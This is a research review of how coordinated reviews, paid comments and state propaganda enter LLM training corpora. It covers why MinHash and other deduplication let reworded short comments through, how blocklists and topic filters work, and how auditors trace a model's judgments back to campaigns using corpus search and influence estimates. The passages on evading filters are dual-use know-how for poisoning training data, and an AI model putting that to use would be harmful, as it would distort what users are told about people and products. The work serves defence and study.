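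Even a saved page may contain little of a campaign. If 5,000 people give a film one star and write nothing, the average on the page might fall from 7.9 to 6.4, which changes only a few tokens. The text extractor may drop the rating if the site displays it as a graphic. Written reviews tend to be short. About 70% of the reviews of the affected games Ribeiro studied have fewer than 100 characters, both during attacks and at other times. Steam also delivers reviews in batches of ten, so a crawler that requests a page once may save only ten of the 7,752 reviews of Feed the Cups.

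If a crawler saved every review and 4% reached the corpus, the same share as for comments in Graf and colleagues' simulation, the corpus would contain about 310 of the reviews. At 25 tokens each, that is about 7,750 tokens. The smallest amount the researchers planted in a model's training data was 26,000 tokens, which moved the model's preference between two companies by three points. News coverage of a review campaign may matter more than the reviews, because journalists write long articles that repeat the complaint next to the work's name, on pages that filters tend to keep.

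### Acclaimed films against commercial hits

If the amount of text about a film determined a model's judgment of it, models should rate blockbusters above little-seen classics. Jee and Shaw (2026) tested this with 200 films in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*. Eighty, such as *Yojimbo*, were on a list that combines decades of critics' rankings but were not among the biggest earners. Another 80, such as *Cars 2*, were among the biggest earners but not on the critics' list. The remaining 40, including *The Godfather*, were on both lists.

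The researchers gave eight models the titles and years of two films, asked which one they preferred, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They randomised the order of the films and collected 20,000 choices from each model, 160,000 in all. Every model chose the acclaimed but obscure films over the commercial hits in most comparisons:

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
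| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Nano: 70.3% | GPT-5.4: 87.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 65.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 77.7% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 3.2: 77.1% | Mistral Large 3: 84.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Turbo: 66.3% | Qwen2.5-Plus: 79.7% |

These percentages probably understate the preference, because after a first round the software mostly paired films of similar strength. Those contests are closer than contests between films paired at random.

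The larger model had the stronger preference in all four families, possibly because larger models know more about obscure films. The OpenAI and Mistral results fit this explanation, because the larger models favoured obscure classics more strongly but treated famous classics much as the smaller ones did. In the Anthropic and Alibaba families, the larger models also had a stronger preference for famous classics over hits, so better knowledge of obscure films can't be the whole explanation.

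Jee and Shaw turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, the same method that ranked language models by how favourably they answer questions about China. It gives each film a single strength. If *Yojimbo* had a strength of 4 and *Cars 2* a strength of 1 (both numbers are invented), the language model should choose *Yojimbo* in 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, of their comparisons. Because a film's strength is the same in every comparison, the method can also predict the result for two films that were never compared.

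Asking which film a model "likes more", or which is "closer to your taste", gave nearly the same ranking as asking which it prefers, with average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. Asking which film it would recommend to a general audience gave a very different ranking, with correlations of only about 0.26 to 0.31. A chatbot's suggestion for a film to watch with the family may therefore have little to do with this preference for critics' favourites.

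### Volume and approval

Jee and Shaw then used regression, which estimates how each characteristic of a film relates to its strength when the others stay the same. They measured public visibility by the number of votes on the film site IMDb, and popular approval by the average IMDb user rating. The outcome was the logarithm of each film's strength, rescaled so that 1 is one standard deviation among the 200 films. The results compare each group with the 40 films that had both acclaim and commercial success:

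| Characteristics taken into account | Acclaim only | Commercial success only |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.22 | −1.19 |
| Era and number of votes | +0.64 | −0.80 |
| Era, number of votes and user rating | +0.55 | −0.15 |

Before adjustment, the obscure classics were slightly weaker than the famous ones. They were stronger once the regression accounted for vote counts, so their apparent weakness may only reflect how little people write about them. The commercial hits' large disadvantage nearly disappeared once the regression accounted for user ratings. Their median rating was 6.98, compared with 8.30 for the films with both kinds of success.

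In the full regression, one extra point of user rating was associated with an increase of 0.71 in strength, while ten times as many votes was associated with an increase of only about 0.22 (0.094 × ln 10). If these relationships were causal, a campaign that made a film more talked about without improving its reputation would have little effect on strength. For example, the commercial hits usually lost even though their median vote count was about 12 times that of the obscure classics.

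But the relationships may not be causal. A fine film tends to get high user ratings, admiring essays and a place in university courses, and a model could learn to rate it highly from the essays without training on the user ratings. A campaign that buys 5,000 top ratings produces none of those essays, so the 0.71 could greatly overstate the campaign's effect. The people who rate models' answers during post-training could also favour prestigious films.

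The figure for votes could be misleading in the opposite direction. A vote count measures how many people rated a film, and much of what people write about a mediocre blockbuster is lukewarm or hostile, whereas a paid campaign produces only praise. The study therefore can't show whether 10,000 uniformly favourable reviews would help a film that critics ignored. None of the regressions distinguished films targeted by campaigns from other films.

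### Known brands and good brands

Experiments with products can separate the effect of a brand's name from the effect of a product's quality. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. All ten had the same rating, price, number of reviews and description. In 670 trials, the models recommended the real brand every time.

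This advantage almost vanished when the invented brand was better. In head-to-head comparisons, the invented brand won only about 4% to 6% of the time with identical specifications, but about 97% of the time when its specifications were clearly better. Chu and Hou estimate that, on average across models, a rating just 0.075 stars higher was enough for the invented brand to win half the time. Models differed widely, however. With the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini but only 22% with Claude Sonnet.

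A threshold this low makes fake reviews valuable when a chatbot compares products using information it has just retrieved. Suppose a moisturiser has 100 genuine reviews that average 4.0 stars, and its maker buys 13 five-star reviews. The average rises to (400 + 65) / 113, or about 4.12. The fake reviews would make up 11.5% of the total, within the British estimate, and the increase in the average would exceed Chu and Hou's threshold.

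Favourable text in a product's description also helped. When an invented brand added social proof, such as user testimonials, with all specifications equal, it won 50.7% of comparisons. With fabricated clinical evidence, it won 73.3%. Testimonials had little effect on Claude (7%) and a large effect on Gemini (81%). As with the ratings, this text was in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what models would learn from testimonials in training.

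The advantage of a known name was smaller with more realistic product pages. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, gave four models five real product pages at a time, with web search off, and changed only the names on one page. That page ranked 0.44 places higher out of five under its true brand than under an invented one. The two studies are consistent if models use a name mostly as a tiebreaker, because real pages give them other reasons to choose.

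Monaco and colleagues' results suggest that familiarity with a brand matters, which is different from liking it. An invented product ranked 0.19 places higher under a lesser-known real brand than under an invented brand. A more popular brand raised it only another 0.05 places, which was not statistically significant. Neither study compared a respected brand with an equally well-known one that had a terrible reputation, which would directly measure the effect of favourable opinion.

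Popularity did make a brand more likely to be mentioned. When Monaco and colleagues asked models for recommendations without supplying any pages, a brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in about 0.9 more answers per hundred. This happened with web search on or off, so the effect probably came from training. A campaign that spreads a brand's name widely might therefore make a model more likely to mention it, without making the model rank it higher when given a set of brands to compare.

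*The Language Blind Spot* (Żatuchin, 2026) also found a larger effect on mentions than on praise. Asking about companies in their home language instead of English raised the share of answers that named a local company by 80 percentage points, but made descriptions of local companies only 6 points more positive on a 100-point scale. All the models could search the web, so training may have contributed little to these differences. Żatuchin works for Rankfor.AI, whose brand reputation index appears in the study.

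### A test on attacked works

Researchers could test the effect of real campaigns by comparing models trained before and after them. They would need works attacked on a known date, similar works that nobody attacked, and answers from models with web search off.

Steam's flags give the dates of these attacks. Ribeiro counted 38 in 2022 and nine in 2023. If a developer has one model with training data ending in late 2021 and another with data ending in late 2023, these 47 attacks would fall between the two cutoffs. Nearly 88% of all the attacks came more than a year after the game's release, so the older model would usually have had some text about the game to learn from.

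Researchers could choose the comparison group by adapting a method from *A network-based matching design for text mining of hyper-polarised online reviews* (Cantone and Tomaselli, 2023). The paper identifies 218 films, albums, series and games on Metacritic with unusually many scores at both extremes, and pairs each with its most similar counterpart on eight measures of quality and prominence. A before-and-after test should use measures from before the attack, because an attack lowers a good game's average score, and matching on the later score would pair it with a mediocre game.

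Each model would then choose between the games in the study and a fixed set of other games, and answer open questions about them. The effect of the campaign is the change for attacked games minus the change for the others:

effect = (attacked, after − attacked, before) − (unattacked, after − unattacked, before)

If attacked games win 60% of their contests in the older model and 48% in the newer one, while the matched games go from 58% to 55%, the attacked games fall 12 points and the matched games fall 3, so the effect is −9 percentage points. Subtracting the matched games' change removes any shift that affects all games alike, such as one caused by a different style of post-training. With 47 pairs and a standard deviation of 15 points between pairs, the standard error would be 15 / √47, or about 2.2 points, so an effect smaller than about 4 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

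The hardest problem is separating the effect of the reviews from the effect of whatever provoked them. Ribeiro suggests that the peak in 2022 came partly from players who objected to developers' statements on the war in Ukraine. News about those statements would also be in the newer model's training data, and could change how it judges a game even if nobody had posted a review. A third group of games, whose developers took similar positions but escaped an attack, could help separate the two effects. Games attacked in 2024 or later would provide another check, because neither model's training data could include those attacks. If the newer model also seemed to judge these games less favorably than the older one did, something other than the reviews would have to be responsible.

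Films and books have no equivalent of Steam's flags. A blog analysis, *IMDb Review-bombing*, looks for films that critics liked but many users rated 1 out of 10, although honest disagreement can produce the same pattern. In an unusual case, Elizabeth Gilbert withdrew her novel *The Snow Forest* before publication after a campaign on Goodreads, according to Rappler. A model could have learned a great deal about the withdrawal from the news, but little about the novel's literary quality from critics.

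A result of zero would also need careful interpretation, because a campaign and the response to it could cancel out in a model's average verdict. Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo (2021), in *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, found that the attack on the game The Last of Us Part II prompted a spontaneous wave of reviews defending the game. If a model trained on both sets of reviews, each could change what it learned about the game without the average changing. Testers should therefore also record how much the answers vary, since a model that praises a game half the time and condemns it the other half has the same average as one that is always lukewarm.

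## Can coordinated text be filtered out before training?

Developers can remove most copies of an article before training, but their usual methods miss reworded comments. Platforms catch campaigns mainly by looking at who posted what and when, and most of that information disappears when a web page becomes training text. At least one developer has filtered out state propaganda by website and topic, but it didn't measure how this affected the model.

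### Exact copies, near-copies and paraphrases

To find exact copies, a program runs every document through a hash function, which turns it into a short number. Identical documents always get the same number, but changing a single letter almost always produces a different one.

The usual method for near-duplicates is MinHash. *LSHBloom* (2024) lists GPT-3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among the models whose makers used it. MinHash estimates how much two texts overlap, often by comparing their sequences of five consecutive words:

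overlap = sequences in both texts / sequences in at least one of them

Nobody can compare every pair among billions of documents, so the program first reduces each document to a signature of 100 numbers. To get each number, it applies a different hash function to every sequence in the document and keeps the smallest result. The probability that two documents get the same number from a given hash function equals their overlap, because every sequence found in either document is equally likely to produce the smallest result.

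Suppose the program divides the 100 numbers into 20 bands of 5 rows, and flags two documents if all five numbers match in at least one band. If the overlap is s, the probability of a flag is:

P(flag) = 1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰

At 80% overlap, each band matches about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The chance that all 20 bands fail to match is about 0.04%, so the program flags the pair more than 99.9% of the time. At 40% overlap, each band matches only 1% of the time, and the program flags the pair about 19% of the time.

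More rows per band make the test stricter. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a corpus covering more than a thousand languages, uses 14 bands of 8 rows. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), on a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, uses 8 bands of 8. The formula gives these chances of a flag:

| Setting | 80% overlap | 40% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bands of 5 | 99.96% | 19% |
| 14 bands of 8 (*FineWeb2*) | 92% | 0.9% |
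| 8 bands of 8 (*Wieszcz-XIX*) | 77% | 0.5% |

Some developers then check the flagged pairs more closely. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one text into the other. This removes false matches, but it can't recover a pair that MinHash never flagged.

An embedding model can find paraphrases because it converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes a method called SemDeDup, which embeds every document, sorts the results into clusters and removes documents that are too close to another in the same cluster. SemDeDup and MinHash together removed about 80% of a collection of web pages on manufacturing. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which describes a system for checking claims, also added an embedding step because MinHash missed paraphrased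 claims.

### Why reworded comments escape

MinHash works well on articles because they are long. A 404-word article has 400 five-word sequences. If an editor changes one word in the middle, five sequences change, and the two versions still share 395 of their 405 distinct sequences, or 98%.

The sentence "Mayor Tarrant is honest and Brackwater is lucky to have her" has only seven five-word sequences. Replacing "lucky" with "fortunate" changes four of them, so the two versions share 3 of 11 distinct sequences, or 27%. With 20 bands of 5, the program would flag them about 3% of the time. A full rewording, such as "Brackwater is fortunate to have an honest mayor like Odile Tarrant", shares no sequences with the original.

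Two news stories with the same comment beneath them overlap even less. If each page has 500 sequences, the two pages share 7 of 993 distinct sequences, and no practical setting would flag them.

Long texts can also escape detection if other material surrounds them. A page that contains a whole state article of 400 sequences, plus 600 of its own, has a 40% overlap with the article, so it has a 19% chance of being flagged in the first setting and less than a 1% chance in FineWeb2's. This may help explain why Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million documents resembling state-coordinated media in CulturaX, even though it had been deduplicated. *Wieszcz-XIX* reports that, after duplicates were removed from its own corpus, about 6% of a sample of documents still shared at least half their text with the rest of the corpus.

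Methods that compare smaller units do better. According to *LSHBloom*, the first version of Dolma removed paragraphs that exactly matched an earlier one. This would catch an unchanged comment if the extractor had made it a separate paragraph. The newer pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025) looks for repeated strings of at least 500 bytes. The sentence about Tarrant is about 60 bytes long, so it would usually stay in the data.

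Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe a more promising method in *TildeOpen LLM*, a paper on a model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde. They used a tool called Onion, which marks a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences have already appeared in the data. The "fortunate" version of the comment would still escape, because only three of its seven sequences would match. But Onion compares each paragraph with everything it has processed so far, so it becomes more likely to catch a campaign's variants as their phrases accumulate. The English data was too large for Onion, so Bergmanis and colleagues relied on the duplicate removal that the makers of their source datasets had already done.

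Embeddings could match the full rewording, but only if the developer separated the comments from the articles first. They would also match sincere comments that make the same point, and a loose threshold might even group "Tarrant is honest" with "Tarrant is dishonest". Searching for paraphrases also takes a lot of computation. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes a search through about 250 gigabytes of training data for reworded test problems, which were sparse and hard to find. Olmo 3's web text is almost 150 times as large, even after duplicate removal.

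Choosing a similarity threshold gets harder as a corpus grows. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues embedded 192 million documents from a corpus without near-duplicates in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026). As the sample grew beyond about ten million documents, the similarity between each document and its nearest neighbour rose faster than expected from the trend in smaller samples. A fixed threshold would therefore flag more documents as the corpus grew, including independently written ones.

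Kazdan and colleagues also compared how a text and its translation would change a model's weights in training. The changes were more similar in more capable models. Paraphrases that a filter treats as different texts may therefore act more like repeated copies when a large model trains on them. However, the experiment used translations and small edits, not reworded opinions.

### What developers do with the copies

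*Olmo 3* reports that exact matching removed 67% of 38.7 billion web documents as duplicates and that MinHash, which finds near-copies, removed 23% of the rest. But the developers ran MinHash separately on 32 parts of the data, so near-copies in different parts could survive. Splitting the data this way can miss many near-copies. *DataComp-LM* (2024) recreated another corpus in 16 parts and removed duplicates within each, and a MinHash search across all the parts then marked 45% of the remaining documents for removal.

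FineWeb was deduplicated within each crawl but not across crawls. If Common Crawl saved Tarrant's comment on the same page in ten different months, FineWeb could contain it ten times. *K2-V2* (2025) instead searched 99 crawls together for duplicates.

Developers remove duplicates mostly to control how often a model trains on each text, and some then repeat selected texts. FineWeb2 kept one copy of each document, recorded how many copies there had been, and used that number to decide how often to repeat the document, up to ten times. In French, documents with a moderate number of copies passed the quality filters more often than unique documents or the most heavily copied ones. Repeating them also improved the models' test scores. A scripted article that thirty newspapers printed could therefore get more weight in training than an article that appeared once.

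*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) also uses copies as a sign of quality. It keeps a document only if at least two public corpora contain it, on the theory that each corpus's filters are an independent test of quality. In Arabic, a model trained on the selected text scored 4.5% higher than one trained on the best single corpus. But the tests aren't fully independent. C4 and CulturaX share more than nine billion tokens of near-duplicate Arabic text, and CulturaX draws partly on the multilingual version of C4. More importantly, a well-written page can pass both corpora's filters without any check on who paid for it.

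### Blocking websites

A blocklist removes every page from the websites on it. The blocklists used for Olmo 3 and FineWeb2 target adult content, and Olmo 3's also covers spam. A developer could add propaganda sites to such a list.

Blocking the known government and news domains would work poorly against Chinese state-coordinated text. It would miss about 88% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to state propaganda. It would also remove about 14.5 million Chinese documents from CulturaX, of which only about 380,000 matched, so a developer would delete about 38 documents for every match. Some of the unmatched documents might also be state propaganda that the researchers' collections didn't include.

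Blocklists suit the Pravda network better, because it publishes on its own sites. Bergmanis and colleagues blocked those sites, along with Russian state media sanctioned by the European Union. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted that text into 200 topics based on which words tended to occur together. They then removed topics with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, about 5% of the Russian documents.

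Bergmanis and colleagues justify filtering by topic on the grounds that Russian law punishes dissent on some of these subjects, so Russian web text about them mostly reflects the state's view. But a topic filter removes an exile's criticism of the war along with the propaganda. The researchers acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. Removing so much might also give any remaining propaganda more influence, because there would be less Russian text to contradict it. They didn't train a comparison model without the filter or test the finished one for political bias, so nobody knows whether the filter helped.

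The Global Disinformation Index proposes a continually updated exclusion list of sites linked to hostile states as a partial solution. It tried such a list only on Claude's web search, where it barely changed how often the answers agreed with the false claims. A list may work better for training, because the pages in a pretraining corpus are often months or years old and a developer can apply today's list to old crawls. For search, a list has to include a new site within days. ChatGPT was citing the fake local newspapers that NPR investigated when the sites were five weeks old, but a developer building a corpus next year would have had time to block them.

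Even a perfect list of propaganda sites would miss copies of the propaganda on other sites and comments under real news stories. A developer would have to block the newspaper's entire site to block Tarrant's comments by domain.

### Treating comments differently

Graf and colleagues suggest three defences that deal with comments more directly, but report no tests of them.

Their first proposal is to have the text extractor remove comments or filter them separately from the article. Removing comments would keep out most of the campaign text that their simulation tracked, as long as the extractor recognised the comment section, but it would not keep out planted articles. It could also discard a lot of useful text, because users' posts are the main content on many forums and question-and-answer sites.

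Filtering comments separately would keep more text and make duplicate removal more useful, since the program could compare comments with one another. But the program would need different settings. If it compared single words instead of five-word sequences, the "lucky" and "fortunate" versions would share 9 of 11 distinct words, or 82%, and it would almost certainly flag them. It would also flag more sincere comments, because short comments about the same mayor use many of the same words.

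Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages that accept comments without an account. Only 23% of the pages with comment systems in their sample did so, so halving the weight of those pages would reduce the total weight of an evenly spread campaign by 11.5%. The articles on those pages would also lose half their weight.

The remaining proposal is to compare saved copies of a page from different crawls and flag pages where new comments have appeared. New comments alone are weak evidence of coordination, because people normally comment after an article goes online. Similar praise of the same person appearing on many pages between the same two crawls would be stronger evidence. The developer would have to compare the copies before removing duplicates, because that step can delete the older ones. Olmo 3's pipeline, for instance, keeps only the most recent of several near-identical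 pages. Comparing crawls a month apart also wouldn't distinguish a burst of posts in one afternoon from posts spread over the month.

Websites could stop some of these comments earlier by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post or flagging repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues note that a few systems, such as WordPress, run a large share of comment sections, so a change to one of them could protect many sites.

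### What platforms know and a corpus doesn't

Social media platforms can find campaigns that wording alone would not reveal. In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) studied campaigns that Twitter had exposed, plus one by South Korea's secret service. They linked two accounts whenever both posted or reposted the same message within one minute of each other. On average, 74% of the accounts in a campaign had at least one such link.

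The researchers expected this because people paid to post have little reason to make each message original. Campaign accounts also posted mostly during office hours, while ordinary users posted more in the evening. On these measures, a sincere German campaign encouraging Covid vaccination looked much like a random sample of users, even though some participants had openly coordinated.

In the Russian campaign aimed at Americans, the method found more than 80% of the accounts and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary users. Because most users don't belong to a campaign, even a 1% error rate can flag more ordinary users than campaign accounts. If 100 of 10,000 accounts belonged to a campaign, the method would correctly flag about 80 and wrongly flag about 99.

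Other researchers look for more kinds of coordination. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) uses five signals: shared reposts, shared links, shared hashtags, reposts within ten seconds of the original and similar wording. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, describe any online action by its type, target, content and time. When a page becomes plain text, usually only the content survives:

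| Information | On the platform | In extracted text |
|---|---|---|
| Who posted | Account and its history | At most a username |
| When | Exact time | Sometimes a date |
| Reposts | Who reposted whom, and when | Usually nothing |
| Links | Full addresses | Often only the visible words |
| Wording | Complete | Mostly complete |

Some of this information still exists in Common Crawl, which stores the code of each page, often including usernames, posting times and link addresses. A developer could look for coordination before extracting the text, but would still lack a platform's private records, such as which accounts log in from the same computer. Wording, the signal that survives extraction, is also the easiest to disguise now that a campaign can have a language model write each comment differently. Schoch and colleagues' data ends in early 2021, before this was common.

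### Counting sources instead of pages

If a developer could tell which texts came from the same source, it could count each claim once per source, either by keeping one text from each source or by dividing each text's weight by the number of texts from its source.

In the earlier example, 60 paid comments raised the share of "honest" after "Mayor Tarrant is" from 10% to 64%. If all 60 counted as one source, the share would be 5 in 41, or 12%, and almost all of the effect would be gone. Partial detection would remove little of it. If the developer recognised only 20 of the comments as related, counted those as one source and counted the other 40 separately, the share would still be 45 in 81, or 56%.

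Wording is also a poor guide to whether texts are independent. When thirty newspapers print the same news agency report, its facts have one source, so counting it once seems reasonable, although thirty editors did decide it was worth printing. Counting identical text once would also correctly reduce a scripted party article to one source. But it would count ten thousand fans who sincerely post the same slogan as one person, and a firm that worded every comment differently as thousands of people.

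Two studies suggest that counting every text once could lower a model's general test scores, which gives developers a practical reason not to do it. FineWeb2 reports better models from repeating moderately copied documents, and Alrashed and Orabona got better models by selecting documents that appeared in several corpora. Neither study measured the effect on opinions about people.

### Who would lose text

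Removing too much genuine text does the most harm in languages with little text online, which also need more protection from campaigns than English does. Graf and colleagues warn that campaigns can saturate these languages more easily. Bergmanis and colleagues had 397 billion tokens of English but only 9.8 billion of Latvian, so they repeated the Latvian text about 2.3 times to give it more weight. This also repeated any campaign text left in it.

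Developers who treated all coordination as suspicious would also harm sincere movements. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found coordination in ordinary political communities as well as in state campaigns, and warned that a yes-or-no classifier can overestimate how many accounts belong to a campaign. Schoch and colleagues object that its comparison groups included members of Congress, whose staff often run their accounts, so ordinary activists may look less coordinated than those groups did. The warning still applies to a corpus filter, which would have much less information than either study had.

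Even with complete information, people disagree about which coordination is illegitimate. Mannocci and colleagues recall that in 2020 teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve seats at a Donald Trump rally they didn't plan to attend. Facebook's head of security said the company wouldn't have acted against this under its rules, because it involved no fake accounts. Google and Twitter removed accounts belonging to the Chinese campaign Spamouflage for being part of an influence operation, but Reddit didn't consider the campaign's posts a violation of its rules.

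A developer that filters a corpus makes such decisions for everyone who later uses the model. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that keyword and domain filters can remove particular facts or events, while filters based on language models can remove whole viewpoints. If someone filters a public dataset this way, other developers may train on it without knowing what is missing. The topic filter that Bergmanis and colleagues used against Russian propaganda would work just as well for a government removing criticism of a war. Bergmanis and colleagues published their criteria, so outsiders can at least dispute them.

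### Removing the text or correcting the model

A developer can also leave the text in and try to correct the model afterwards. Ordinary post-training partly corrects it without anyone having to identify the planted text, although this worked much less well in Graf and colleagues' smallest model than in their largest.

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain text. Researchers have mostly tested it on dangerous knowledge, copyrighted books and facts about invented people, and have often found that a little more training restores much of the removed material. A developer would also have to find a campaign's comments before unlearning them, just as they would to filter them out.

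The developer could instead train the model to give a different answer about Tarrant. That requires no search through the corpus, but someone has to notice that the model's current answer is suspect and decide what it should be. If she is honest, training meant to counter the campaign could make the model less accurate. Removing the paid comments from the data means no one has to choose the answer, because it can then depend on whatever independent text remains.

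Retraining the model without the campaign text is the surest correction, but it also takes the most compute, since pretraining used more than 90% of the compute for Olmo 3's base model. A developer that discovers a campaign after training would probably adjust the current model and filter the campaign text out of the next model's training data.

The evidence doesn't yet show whether filtering or post-training works better. Bergmanis and colleagues filtered real propaganda but didn't measure the effect. Graf and colleagues measured the effect of post-training, but only on comments they had planted. Researchers could compare the approaches by planting the same comments in the training data for two models, then filtering the data for one and applying unlearning to the other after training. They would also need to compare both with a model that had never trained on the comments.

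## How can an auditor trace a model's judgment back to a campaign?

An auditor has to establish four things: that the campaign existed, that its text entered the training corpus, that the model learned from the text, and that the model's judgment would have been different without it. No published study appears to have shown all four for one real campaign and one commercial model. How far an auditor can get depends mostly on what the developer has released:

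| What to establish | With the corpus, weights and training code | With the weights alone | With a chat interface alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign existed | Outside evidence only | Outside evidence only | Outside evidence only |
| Its text entered the corpus | Search the corpus | A memorisation test, which misses most text | The same test, which post-training may block |
| The model learned from it | Influence estimates | Compare the probabilities of posted comments and unposted drafts | Compare models with different training cutoffs |
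| The judgment would have differed | Retrain without the text | No direct test | No direct test |

Outside evidence includes the leaked Zhanggong emails, Piro's filings with the Justice Department and platforms' account records. Testing the model can't replace such evidence, because paid and sincere praise can have identical wording.

Waight and colleagues drew their evidence for the later steps from an open corpus, several commercial models and an open model that they trained further. Each finding makes the others more plausible, but the researchers never traced the same text through a single model from corpus to judgment.

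### Searching the training data

Search tools build an index first, because reading through trillions of words for every query would take too long. Infini-gram, a search engine for training corpora, sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so all occurrences of "Brackwater is lucky" are next to each other in the list. A program can find them by repeatedly halving the list, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary, and a list of a trillion positions takes about 40 halvings.

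An index of this kind can be six times as large as the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a compressed version that is only 44% of the text's size. They indexed 46 terabytes of text from two training corpora and three Common Crawl releases from early 2025. Indexing this much text would take one large server 50 days, and they estimate that all of Common Crawl would take about 1,200 server-days. The public can search the collection through a web page, and counting a short phrase takes less than half a second. With this tool, they found that up to 40% of the entries they checked from SQuAD, a widely used reading test for models, were already on the web.

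The search finds only exact matches, so a query for "lucky to have her" misses "fortunate to have her". An auditor with a leaked set of the firm's comments should also search for the name of the invented Mayor Tarrant and read the results. Finding nothing in these corpora is only weak evidence that the comments are absent from a commercial developer's private corpus.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that starts from a model's answer instead. It covers three of the Allen Institute's Olmo models, whose complete training data is public (3.2 billion documents for the largest of them). The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, and keeps those made up of the rarest words. For an answer of average length (458 tokens), it keeps 23 stretches. It fetches up to ten documents for each, merges overlapping results,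 and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

Tracing an answer takes about 4.5 seconds on a server with 40 terabytes of fast disks. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the retrieved documents from 0 to 3, and the top-ranked ones averaged 1.82.

A matching passage may not have caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against assuming it did. Suppose an Olmo model writes that Brackwater is "lucky to have her", and the tool finds the phrase in twelve paid comments. The model may have learned the phrase from thousands of texts about other people, and its good opinion of Tarrant from a newspaper profile that shares no wording with the answer. The auditor can partly check this by tracing answers about other mayors. If the model also calls their towns lucky, the phrase is weak evidence of the campaign's influence.

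### Estimating which documents mattered

Influence estimates try to measure cause instead of similarity. They predict how much the model's loss on an answer would change if a given document had been missing from its training. Most versions use some form of this calculation:

influence = g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Here g is the gradient, which has one number per weight showing how strongly and in which direction training on a text would push that weight. H describes the curvature of the loss as a function of the weights. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion times a billion entries, so every practical method approximates it.

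A model with two weights can illustrate the calculation if we ignore H. Suppose the answer "Tarrant is honest" has the gradient (2, 1). A paid comment with the gradient (1, 1) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so training on it makes the answer more likely. A football report with the gradient (1, −2) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0, so training on it makes no difference to the answer's likelihood.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind described here. They ranked all 365 million passages in the training data of a model with 8 billion parameters. The index took up 87 terabytes with compressed gradients, even though the data came to only 160 billion tokens, a small fraction of what commercial models train on.

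To find out how accurate such estimates are, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, compared four methods with the results of actually retraining a model 400 times. A correlation of 1 would mean that a method ranked the effects perfectly:

| Method | What it needs | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run, replayed | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Several saved stages of training | 0.39 |
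| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar (Chang and colleagues' method) | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

Only a developer, or someone repeating a fully open training run, has the access that the near-perfect method needs. The comparison also used a small 2019 model, GPT-2, and tested short additional training instead of pretraining.

The accuracy of these estimates also depends on how the model was trained. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best method's correlation for a one-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.28 to 0.67, depending on the step size of the weight updates. In small image models, the estimates were worse for examples that came early in training, so comments from the start of a long pretraining run may be especially hard to trace. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites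 several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of actually changing the data.

An accurate influence ranking can have surprising sentences at the top. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a training step on a sentence that stated a fact raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.52 percentage points on average. A step on one of the top-ranked sentences raised it by 0.90 points, although many of those sentences didn't state the fact. Some only reinforced a common answer, such as "English" for questions about languages.

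Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence estimates on facts that small models failed to learn when the relevant sentences were removed from their training data. At most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and at most 26% did in a model trained on Wikipedia. With one method, 66% of the top sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one half. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked high, because the method gives extra weight to a name in a very short text. For Tarrant, the top-ranked texts might be notices about Brackwater's bins. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to "unwarranted blame", and an auditor who names a newspaper or a firm based on a ranking takes that risk.

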